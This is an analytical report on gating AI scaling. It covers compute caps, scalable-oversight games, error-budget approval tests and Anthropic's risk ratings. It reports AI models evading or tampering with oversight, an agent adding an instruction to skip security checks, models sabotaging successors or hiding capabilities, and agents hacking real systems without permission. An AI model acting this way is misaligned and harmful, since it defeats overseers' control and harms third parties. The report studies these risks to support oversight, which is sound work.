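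This research covers ordinary tasks and mostly harmless failures, so it can't give a value for k, but it suggests why k might be above 1. A larger step is more likely to include a sudden improvement and takes developers further past it before evaluators can test again. If dangerous abilities behave more like the 18 predictable tasks, evaluators could allow larger steps without losing much accuracy, but nobody knows yet whether they do.

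### Supervising a model that is much stronger

Evaluators may use AI models to help judge a stronger one, and those helpers could become less reliable as the gap in capability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with games between pairs of language models. One model played a supervisor, and the other, usually stronger, was told to defeat the supervision. The four games included judging a debate and checking code for hidden faults. The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and fitted trends relating a model's general rating to its skill in each role.

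From these trends, they estimated how often supervision would succeed when the stronger model's general rating was 400 points higher. The success rates were 51.7% for the debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so even the debate result is barely better than chance. Success generally became less likely as the gap widened.

Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if people bridged the gap in several stages. A trusted model would supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise the next, and every stage would have to succeed. This is the same trade-off as the choice of step size. On the Elo scale, the supervisor's chance of success in one stage is

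1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

where g is how many points stronger the other model is at the game. Suppose that a supervisor has an advantage of 600 points over an equally capable opponent, because supervising is the easier role, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The table gives the chance that supervision succeeds all the way across a gap of 400 points, with and without that advantage.

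| Number of stages | Supervisor has a 600-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 9% |
| 2 | 83% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 2% |

If the supervisor has an advantage over an equally capable opponent, two stages are better than one, but four are slightly worse than two because there are more chances to fail. Without that advantage, every extra stage makes the outcome worse. Engels and colleagues proved the general result that one stage is best when the roles gain equally from general ability and the supervisor has no such advantage. In their fitted trends for the game about code, two stages were best for part of the range and one stage was best for larger gaps.

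For a compute cap, this means dividing an increase into smaller steps is useful only if evaluators are already good at judging a model about as capable as their tools. Otherwise, they should improve the tools first. The games are a limited guide to how good evaluators are in practice, because the stronger models were told to deceive and had not learned to do so in training. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, although a model that escapes supervision in one stage could sabotage the next. An Elo point does not correspond to a fixed amount of compute, so the success rates do not convert directly into risks for steps of 2× or 10×.

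### More capable models under the same cap

Governments control the amount of compute, but the danger depends on what developers can do with it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because inspectors can measure it before training begins, while nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

A fixed compute cap limits capability less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A year of this progress has the same effect as doubling the cap 1.6 times. At that rate, after a little over eight years, developers limited to 10^26 FLOP could train models that would need 10^30 FLOP today, the last step in the series, without passing any of the gates.

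Progress of this kind makes each step larger than the increase in compute alone. If governments double the cap once a year, models advance by the equivalent of about 2.6 doublings, or 6×. With the invented values from the first table, the risk of that step is 0.77%, but evaluators who counted only compute would estimate 0.2%. To limit the advance to the equivalent of one doubling a year, governments would have to lower the cap by a third each year.

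The average also hides sudden jumps. According to another estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, a gain of almost three doublings. A similar discovery between two gates would be close to a 10× step taken without review.

The estimate of threefold progress comes from a period when researchers were free to publish and had rapidly growing amounts of compute for experiments. A cap might slow their progress, and Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training. They admit that the ban is controversial, but without it they expect the smallest amount of hardware that inspectors have to monitor to keep shrinking until ordinary computers become dangerous.

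Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, either by training it further on selected tasks (post-training) or by letting it do more calculation when it answers a question. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites studies in which post-training produced large differences between models with similar compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. But someone could still find a better way to prompt an old model, so a model that was safe when it passed a gate might later prove more capable than evaluators thought.

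Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to adjust the cap. If a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, experts could lower the cap. The proposal does not use the tests as the limit itself, because tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones.

The loss might also help measure step size. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, have the same capabilities, even when researchers could not have predicted those capabilities. A more efficient algorithm that lowered perplexity at the same compute would then count as a larger step. But Lourie and colleagues found that measuring perplexity on a different set of texts could reverse which of two training sets appeared better. Pretraining perplexity also does not reflect what a model learns in post-training.

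### The risk of waiting

A long review can make a gate more accurate, but during the review a state outside the agreement may develop a dangerous model, or a signatory may do so in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. With a stepped cap, governments would face a smaller version of this choice at every gate.

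Suppose the next step carries a 0.5% risk if taken today, each year of safety research halves that risk, and waiting carries a risk of 0.1% a year.

| Years of waiting | Risk of the step | Waiting risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 0.125% | 0.2% | 0.325% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.36% |

Two years is the best wait in this example. A third year would reduce the risk of the step by only 0.06 percentage points but add 0.1 points of waiting risk. A longer wait could be right if research also made later steps safer. Economists have built more general models of such delays, which also count the benefits that people lose by waiting.

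The table counts no waiting risk after governments take the step, but raising the cap does not end a covert project. If the project would be just as dangerous afterwards, it gives governments no reason to hurry. Waiting adds risk only to the extent that the step would reduce the danger, for instance by giving signatories better tools for finding secret data centres or defending against rogue models. A step could also increase the danger if thieves stole the stronger model or rivals copied the methods used to train it.

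The waiting risk depends largely on who is outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Suppose this competitor is two years behind and doubles its training compute every six months, the historical rate Gan cites. It is then four doublings behind. If the signatories double their cap once a year, the competitor gains one doubling on them each year and draws level after four years. If they raise the cap by 4× a year, they keep their lead but remain under pressure to maintain that pace whatever the evaluators find.

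Export controls on chips could slow the competitor without forcing the signatories to take larger steps. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to states outside the agreement and, as a last resort, permit sabotage or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence. These measures might reduce the AI risk from waiting, but governments would also have to count the risk that strikes could start a war.

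Covert projects become harder to prevent as algorithms improve. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. At full speed, those chips would take about 200 years to train a model using 10^26 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about ten months. The waiting risk would therefore tend to rise over a long series. With a year's review at each gate, a series of fourteen gates would take ten years longer than a series of four, so governments that can't control the spread of algorithms have a reason to prefer fewer or faster reviews.

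A signatory that fears falling behind could also leave. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A state could then give notice at the start of a year-long review and be free of the cap eight months before the evaluators finish. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Such terms would protect the review better, but they might discourage states from joining the agreement.

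## Model updates approved under a fixed error budget

Proposals for a stepped compute cap do not specify how often a gate may be wrong. Statisticians have studied a lower-stakes version of this problem, in which a company repeatedly updates its software and each approval might be a mistake. They fix the total chance of a mistake in advance and divide it among the approvals, much as a regulator would divide a risk budget among compute steps.

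### Updates that are each slightly worse

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has historically approved medical prediction software only in "locked" form, meaning the manufacturer may not change it without another review. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers release updates on their own if they followed a procedure it had already approved. It did not specify how such a procedure should decide whether to approve an update. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares several possible rules.

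Feng and colleagues give the example of ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It found 87% of real blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one (its specificity). An update might improve one of these measures while making the other slightly worse. They therefore call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a small margin worse on any. In their simulations, the margin was 5 percentage points.

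Comparing each update only with the version before it can let performance decline over many updates, even though it sounds reasonable for one. Say an update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next update does the reverse. Each is acceptable compared with the previous version, but together they lower both sensitivity and specificity by 1.25 points. Ten such pairs would lower each by 12.5 points. Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". They first noticed it in drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be not much worse than the last one approved.

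Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that kept proposing updates of this kind for 200 rounds. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Rule | Compares each update with | Updates approved | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (approves no updates) | 0 | 78.8% |
| Reset | the current version | 8.9 | 71.5% |
| Baseline | the original version | 1.2 | 77.9% |
| Bad Approval Count (BAC) | every version approved so far | 1.0 | 77.8% |

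Reset lost about 7 points of sensitivity and a similar amount of specificity. Baseline did well in this simulation, but it fails once the software has improved. In another simulation, the proposed updates got better for 15 rounds and then alternated between worse and better. Baseline kept approving versions that were better than the poor original but worse than the current version, and ended at about 75% on both measures, compared with 80% for Reset and BAC. An AI regulator who asked only whether a new model was much more dangerous than the last one would be applying the same rule as Reset.

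### Limiting the number of bad approvals

BAC also limits how often chance leads to a wrong approval. Each test has an allowance, which is the highest probability that it approves an unacceptable update. The allowances add up to at most 0.2 over any window of about 15 rounds, so the expected number of wrong approvals in that window is also at most 0.2. Because this bound is a sum, it holds even if the tests are not independent. Fifteen equal allowances would be 1.3% each, about a quarter of the 5% that Reset uses for every test.

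A smaller allowance requires stronger evidence, so BAC is slower to approve good updates. Feng and colleagues simulated 20 rounds in which every proposed update was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. Average sensitivity was 79.0% if the manufacturer installed every update, 77.1% under Reset, 75.3% under BAC and 68.2% with no updates. BAC kept most of the benefit of updating but lost some by guarding against bad updates, which this simulation did not include.

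When a test drops out of the 15-round window, its allowance becomes available again. The total number of bad approvals can therefore grow with time, as it can with COSPAR's restarting windows, and ten windows in a row could contain two on average. A window that never ends would prevent this, but the allowances would never return, and new tests would have to share whatever was left. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the Greek letter they use for a test's allowance. Feng and colleagues conclude that their rules can't control errors indefinitely without approving far fewer good updates. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

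Their second rule restores part of the allowance whenever a version proves better than an earlier benchmark. It limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements. This may suit a manufacturer that can tolerate an occasional dip in accuracy, but it would not suit a compute cap, because earlier successful steps do not make up for a later catastrophe.

All these guarantees assume that patients and their illnesses stay much the same. In one simulation, the relative quality of the versions changed over time, and BAC approved updates that looked better only when it tested them. Sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for the original version without updates, although the averages over the whole run were closer (69% and 71%). *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) identifies this as the main weakness of the earlier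 rules and looks for replacements that still work when the data shift.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the change is useful. Nobody knows how to find such proofs for large learning systems in practice. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test.

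At attempt k, the system freezes a candidate and its current version and sets an error allowance α_k. It then collects fresh evidence and installs the candidate only if a test shows that the candidate has a higher average score than the current version. A candidate that is actually no better must pass with probability at most α_k. The system may choose candidates and allowances based on earlier results, but the allowances must never add up to more than a fixed total δ. The chance of ever installing a non-improving update is then provably at most δ.

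The proof is short. For each attempt,

P(candidate k is no better and passes) ≤ average value of α_k

because a candidate that is no better passes with probability α_k at most, and one that is better can't cause this kind of error. The additive upper bound then limits the chance of at least one error to the sum of the allowances, which is δ or less. Each allowance must hold given everything that happened before that test.

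If the number of tests K is known, each test can have an allowance of δ/K. If K is unknown, Wu and colleagues suggest δ/[k(k+1)] for test k. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K allowances add up to δ × K/(K+1), which stays below δ however many tests are run. With δ at 5%, the two schedules compare as follows.

| Test | Equal shares for 20 tests | δ/[k(k+1)] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
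| 4 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.045% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.012% |

The second schedule avoids the problem COSPAR had when it guessed how many missions there would be, but it gives late tests very small allowances. A failed test also uses up its allowance, so developers who submit many weak candidates make it harder for later ones to pass.

A gate for compute steps could use the same rule, with "dangerous" in place of "no better" and the gate's false acceptance rate as the allowance. The invented example at the start assumed a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and a 20% chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe once approved. With those figures, a δ of 5% limits the cumulative risk to 10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1%, regardless of the number of gates. A constant false acceptance rate of 5% at each gate gave a cumulative risk of about 1% over ten gates.

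### Errors avoided and improvements missed

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a small mathematical task. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by cutting each one into intervals, and an update changes the number of intervals. The score is the share of areas that the program gets right to within a set tolerance. The researchers knew the true score of every setting, so they could tell which approvals were mistakes. They ran each policy 2,000 times for 40 rounds. These are the results for a tolerance of 0.001:

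| Policy | Runs with at least one non-improving update | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then tests with a total of δ = 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Refuse every update | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening used only eight comparisons per candidate, and in three quarters of the runs it let through at least one update that made the program worse. Proper tests required eight to nine times as much evaluation and made no such errors in 2,000 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.19%. Using a fixed total error budget did no better than testing each update separately at 5%. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even screening made no mistakes, so the extra tests had no benefit.

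Testing each update separately at 5% and fixing the total error rate did give different results in a set of artificial simulations, where updates could help, harm or change nothing. The separate tests approved a non-improving update in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% under the fixed total. Almost all of the errors avoided were updates that changed nothing, so avoiding them brought little benefit. The fixed total also missed more good updates. When no update could raise the score by more than 0.1, it approved an average of 0.32 useful updates per run, compared with 1.3 for the separate tests.

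The main reason is that the allowances shrink while the amount of evidence stays the same. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance that an update with a true gain of 0.1 passes a test limited to 512 observations, and the best that any test could do under the same conditions.

| Test | Allowance | Chance of approval, test used | Chance of approval, best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 24% | 62% |
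| 2 | 0.83% | 15% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.6% | 15% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help considerably at the first gate. By the fortieth, even a perfect one would refuse 96% of these improvements.

### How much evidence the tests need

More observations can make up for smaller allowances. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a number that is always enough for one simple test:

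n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true gain in average score on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the allowance, and β is the chance of missing the gain. For a gain of 0.05, such as five more correct answers per hundred, 2/μ² is 800. A 90% chance of detecting it means β is 10%.

With δ at 5% and the shrinking schedule, the first test has an allowance of 2.5% and needs about 800 × (1.92 + 1.52)² ≈ 9,500 observations. The twentieth has an allowance 210 times smaller, 0.012%, but needs only 73% more observations, about 800 × (3.01 + 1.52)² ≈ 16,400. All twenty tests together need about 286,000 observations. Equal shares would require 12,600 per test, or 252,000 in total, so knowing the number of tests in advance reduces the total by about 12%.

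The size of the gain matters far more, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a gain of 0.025 takes four times as many observations as detecting a gain of 0.05, and a gain of 0.01 takes 25 times as many. Evaluators can use a very strict error budget if they can easily repeat a trial and are looking for a fairly large effect.

### Why a catastrophe does not fit this test

The method works because evaluators can try the candidate thousands of times and see each result. An update might answer five more questions per hundred correctly but cause a disaster once in 100 million uses. The twentieth test, of 16,400 observations, would have about a one in 6,000 chance of including the disaster, and if it did, the harm would already have happened. The update might still pass, because each observation is scored between 0 and 1 and a catastrophe could lower the total by no more than a wrong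 answer would.

Wu and colleagues write that their result "does not bound catastrophic tail losses", and that budget accounting "cannot repair a misspecified objective, contaminated confirmation data, or a changed evaluator". They also assume that the system cannot alter the software that tests it, its access to the test data or the record of allowances already used. A capable AI model trying to pass a gate would have an incentive to tamper with all three.

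Timing is a further problem for a compute cap. Wu and colleagues distinguish testing a finished model from testing the procedure that trains it. Evaluators can test a finished model with a new question for each observation, but to test the procedure they need a new training run for each one. The gate for a compute step comes before the larger model exists, so it requires a test of the procedure, and nobody can carry out 9,500 training runs at the scale of the next cap. A test of the finished model could still control its release, but only after the training has taken place.

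Wu and colleagues also tested the method on two attempted updates to a real image classifier. The first raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in 25,000 comparisons and passed. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the gain disappeared in the confirmation test, so the system kept the existing version. The test shows that the procedure can run on a real model, but two attempts are too few to confirm an error rate over a long series.

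### A ceiling on approvals of safe models

A gate that almost never approves a dangerous model may also reject most safe ones. In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) calculates how severe this trade-off is.

Imagine that evaluators give each model a safety score and approve it if the score is above a threshold. Safe models tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. Scrivens assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread. If the gate makes N decisions, the expected number of safe models it approves is at most

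N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

- N is the number of gates, and the formula counts one safe model for each.
- B is the error budget, the sum of the false acceptance rates at all the gates.
- Δ is the separation, the distance between the average scores of safe and dangerous models, in standard deviations.
- Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.
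- Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation, which starts from a share and gives the value of x.

In the derivation, dangerous models have an average score of 0 and safe models have an average score of Δ. If the budget is split equally, each gate can approve a fraction B/N of dangerous models, so the threshold is −Φ⁻¹(B/N). The fraction of safe models above that threshold is Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other use of the same scores would approve more safe models at the same false acceptance rate. Splitting the budget unequally would not approve more safe models either, because each equal increase in a gate's share adds fewer approvals than the last.

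With ten gates and a total error budget of 1%, each gate may approve one dangerous model in 1,000, which sets the threshold at 3.09. If Δ is 1, each gate then approves at most about 2% of safe models. The table gives this maximum for other values of Δ.

| Separation Δ | 4 gates, B = 1% | 10 gates, B = 1% | 20 gates, B = 1% | 10 gates, B = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 21% | 14% | 10% | 37% |
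| 3 | 58% | 46% | 39% | 75% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% | 76% | 95% |

Improving the separation helps more than reducing the number of gates. With a separation of 3, reducing the gates from twenty to four raises the share of safe models approved from 39% to 58%. With ten gates, improving the separation from 3 to 4 raises that share from 46% to 82%.

Wrong refusals also use up the budget. If developers respond to each refusal by building a new model and trying again, ten approvals take more than ten attempts, and the same 1% budget has to cover them all. Even if every model is safe, developers would need about 13 attempts on average with a separation of 4 and about 29 with a separation of 3. With a separation of 1, a billion attempts would not be enough.

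The budget B is stricter than a limit on cumulative risk of the same size, because not every model is dangerous and not every dangerous model causes a catastrophe. With the earlier values of 10% and 20% for those two probabilities, a cumulative risk of 1% allows B to be 50%, or 5% at each of ten gates. Each gate could then approve 26% of safe models at a separation of 1, 64% at 2 and 91% at 3. Regulators who relied on those two probabilities would refuse far fewer safe models, but if either probability were wrong, their estimate of the total risk would be wrong by the same factor.

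### How far the ceiling applies to compute steps

Scrivens's best-known claim is that an endless series of updates has a finite expected number of safe approvals if the false acceptance rates shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, for instance in proportion to 1/n². The schedule δ/[k(k+1)] shrinks at this rate. Scrivens notes an exception for sums that converge very slowly, such as that of 1/(n ln² n), where a good classifier might go on approving safe updates for ever.

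This theorem does not apply to a series of ten or twenty compute steps, because the series is finite. Scrivens says that a classifying gate may be adequate for 100 steps or fewer if the budget is generous. The finite formula still applies, but the strictness of the budget is a bigger problem than the length of the series. A single gate with a false acceptance rate of 1% and a separation of 1 would already refuse 91% of safe models.

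The formula uses one value of Δ for every gate. If the separation changes between gates, using the largest value still gives a valid ceiling, but it may be far too optimistic. More capable models might become better at hiding dangerous abilities, which would reduce the separation as the stakes rose. Better tools for examining a model's internal workings could increase the separation.

Evaluators can also increase the separation by averaging n test results. If the errors are independent, the separation grows with √n. Sixteen tests with a separation of 1 each would give a combined separation of 4, and the share of safe models that pass ten gates under a 1% budget would rise from 2% to 82%. Wu and colleagues' sample sizes have the same effect. But averaging reduces only random error, not a blind spot that all the tests share.

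The normal distribution may be the least realistic assumption, because a strict gate depends on the few dangerous models that look safest. If 1% of dangerous models are indistinguishable from safe ones, the gate approves the same share of them as of safe models. To keep its false acceptance rate at 0.1%, it can then approve at most 10% of safe models, however large the separation between the other models. Evaluators who estimated Δ from ordinary dangerous models would miss this limit.

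Nobody has measured Δ for tests of frontier AI models. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion paper, reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 for three simulated robots. With so little separation, a gate that approved 0.1% of unsafe changes would approve only about 0.14% of safe ones. However, these were random changes to small neural networks, and the classifiers had little information about the effects of each change. Evaluators who spend weeks testing one model should be able to achieve a larger Δ.

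The companion paper also tried eighteen classifiers on a network with 240 parameters that steered a robot around obstacles. One approved 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 rounds, rejected every change after round 42. In a separate test with artificial data and a separation of 2, the best classifier approved 86% of safe cases and 18.5% of unsafe ones, which is about as good as the formula permits. Scrivens still counts it as a failure, because a constant error rate adds up without limit over an endless series of changes. For ten steps, evaluators could raise the threshold, and the table shows how much that would reduce approvals of safe changes.

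### Proof instead of classification

Scrivens's solution is a gate that approves a change only with a mathematical proof that the change is safe. If the proofs are correct, the gate never approves a dangerous change, so it uses none of the error budget.

In the example, a robot controller keeps a known minimum distance from every obstacle on a fixed set of test routes. If engineers can prove a limit on how far a given change in the controller's parameters moves the robot's path, they can approve any change too small to use up that distance. For the network with 240 parameters, the minimum distance was 0.292 and the proven bound was 141 units of movement per unit of change, so any change smaller than 0.292/141 ≈ 0.0021 was safe. To change the controller further, engineers repeat the calculation with the updated parameters.

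The permitted changes become smaller as networks grow. At 17,408 parameters, the limit on the size of a change was about 0.00003. For a language model with seven billion parameters, Scrivens calculates that only about two small steps of fine-tuning would stay within the proven limit. The experiments on language models therefore used estimated bounds, multiplied by five as a precaution. In a test on GPT-2, an early language model, all 50 changes within the estimated limit were safe, but 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

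The proof also depends on what counts as safe. For GPT-2, "safe" meant that the model did not become much worse at predicting text. In the companion paper, a stricter set of 50 test prompts caught 20 violations that a simpler check had missed. Scrivens says the experiment validates the method of limiting changes but not the adequacy of the safety test.

This kind of proof is poorly suited to a compute step, because developers would usually train the larger model from scratch, often with a different design, rather than make a small change to the old one. Proof-based gates might suit minor updates to a model that has already passed, and regulators could save their error budget for the large steps. But someone would first have to express "does not cause a catastrophe" in a form usable in a proof.

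### Later work

Wu and colleagues' revised paper uses a different argument to reach a related limit. The expected number of approvals is finite if the allowances have a finite sum and there is a fixed ceiling on how strongly the evidence from one test can favour a candidate. They stress that not every system with a lifetime error limit must stop improving, because testers may be able to collect more evidence over time. Their bound is too large to help predict when approvals would stop. For tests with 512 observations, it is δ × 2^512.

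They describe two further systems from 2026. SEA, which Biswa Sengupta released in July, uses their spending schedule in a broader design for AI agents that modify themselves. It includes tests that remain valid if researchers check the results repeatedly, but Sengupta does not prove that the whole combination is safe, because each accepted change also alters the data the agent will encounter next. Safe Harness, by Qianshu Cai and colleagues, followed in September. It gives guarantees for a finite number of updates and distinguishes two reasons improvement can stall: the system may no longer find good changes, or the tests may be unable to confirm them.

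*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that test scores can mislead. In one study it cites, acceptance scores rose while an outside check found fewer correct results. In another, researchers planted flawed tasks in the tests of an AI agent that could rewrite its own instructions. The agent added an instruction to skip a standard check that a website is genuine. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement with clean tests.

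## AI model releases judged one at a time

AI companies release new models every few months, so they already go through a long series of approvals. They decide on each model mainly by written argument, without a fixed error budget. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published risk ratings for several of its strongest models since 2025 and called the risk "very low" each time.

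### Anthropic's ratings

The ratings below are for misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The first comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, the second from Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the third from its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 restates the rating for Claude Fable 5, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the rating for Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5*. The last comes from a company-wide risk report, which Axios covered in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

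| Published | Models | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025, chiefly Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
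| August 2026 | Models in use in mid-July, including an internal "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic gives these ratings in words, without a probability or a time period, and has changed what they cover. In February, it rated the risk that a model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, excluding threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. The August definition, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is broader. It covers the total expected harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent, including deliberately engineered misalignment.

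Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 0.01% chance of a hundred million deaths both come to 10,000 expected deaths, so a rating of expected harm isn't enough to work out the probability, which would be necessary for a risk budget.

The rise from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its main arguments still pointed to a very low risk but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. He adds that it rated the engineered kind of risk, which is part of the total, as "low", so the total could not have been lower. The change therefore reflects the incidents, greater doubt and a wider definition, in unknown proportions.

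### What the ratings could add up to

If "very low" meant, for illustration, a 0.1% to 1% chance of catastrophe per release, eight independent releases would carry a total risk of 0.8% to 7.7%. If one of the eight were instead rated "low", meaning 1% to 5%, the total would be 1.7% to 11.5%. At the lower end, that one release would carry more risk than the other seven together. Three companies that each made eight "very low" releases would have a combined risk of 2.4% to 21.4%.

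Anthropic's wording also leaves open whether "very low" risk applies to each release or to each year, which affects the total. Suppose "very low" means 0.5% and a company releases eight models in two years, each replacing the one before. If the 0.5% applies to each release, the total risk is 3.9%. If it applies to each year in which the company has such a model in use, the total is 1%, however many models it releases.

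Anthropic combines the risks of models in use at the same time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of its voluntary safety rules, requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, and includes an overall assessment. This resembles a nuclear plant's updated risk assessment, which also counts earlier changes. But each report describes the situation on one date, and does not add the risk the company ran in the previous period or the risk from models it has yet to build. The August report covers future models only to the extent that present ones might corrupt them.

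Even a single model poses several risks that need to be added up. In August, Anthropic assessed misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons, and listed eight pathways for misalignment alone. If each pathway had a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe and no two ever did so together, the total would be 0.8%. Mowshowitz considers the list insufficient, partly because it concentrates on intentional harm and omits harm a model causes incidentally while pursuing something else. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats.

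METR (2026), an outside reviewer, disagreed with another of the ratings. It found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

### What a safe release shows about the next one

Anthropic counts its experience with earlier models as evidence. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that experience, and the company justified its rating for Opus 5 partly by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. This argument is reasonable when two models are similar and the first has been in use for some time, but a mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to the rating for Opus 5.

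A few safe releases provide very little statistical evidence that the risk is low. If every release has the same independent risk, eight releases without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above 31% per release. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take 299 safe releases, and ruling out a risk above 0.1% would take 2,995. Almost all the support for a "very low" rating therefore has to come from tests of the model and knowledge of how its developers trained it.

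Also, no one can be sure yet that the earlier releases were safe. In one of Anthropic's eight pathways, a model hides a weakness in code to help a later model, and in another, a model corrupts the training data of its successors. Either could happen without visible harm at the time, so the company would count the release as a success even though it had made the next one more dangerous.

The ratings also share an assumption. Anthropic's first claim in August was that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as the ability to plan something harmful without leaving signs in their written reasoning. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now but expects it to become less so as models improve. If the claim stops being true at some level of capability, the first model above that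 level could receive the same favourable rating as the models below it.

### What the gates missed in 2026

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) based on models from Anthropic and from OpenAI reached real organisations' systems without permission. In one of two letters to Anthropic about the incidents, the office of US Representative Greg Casar also described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations.

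A follow-up letter from Casar's office deals with the delay in finding the problem. Anthropic says its earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, the company began reviewing its test records. So when it rated Fable 5 as "very low" in June, it did not know about an incident that had already happened.

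These failures most directly affect the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe before anyone stops it. If such a model makes one attempt a month, each with a 5% chance of success, developers who catch the first failed attempt immediately and withdraw the model face a 5% chance of catastrophe. If they take three months to notice, the chance is 14%.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in a sample. Mowshowitz writes that agents had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one of Anthropic's evaluations, and that three of these cases, or about one in 47,000, involved hacking real websites. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the records at random would have had about a 20% chance of seeing at least one of the three.

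A failure in one safeguard can affect the assessments of several models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report disclosed that the unfiltered chats took place over eleven months. Anthropic has released several models in a period of that length. Evaluators who assumed that the filters were always on would have made the same error about each model.

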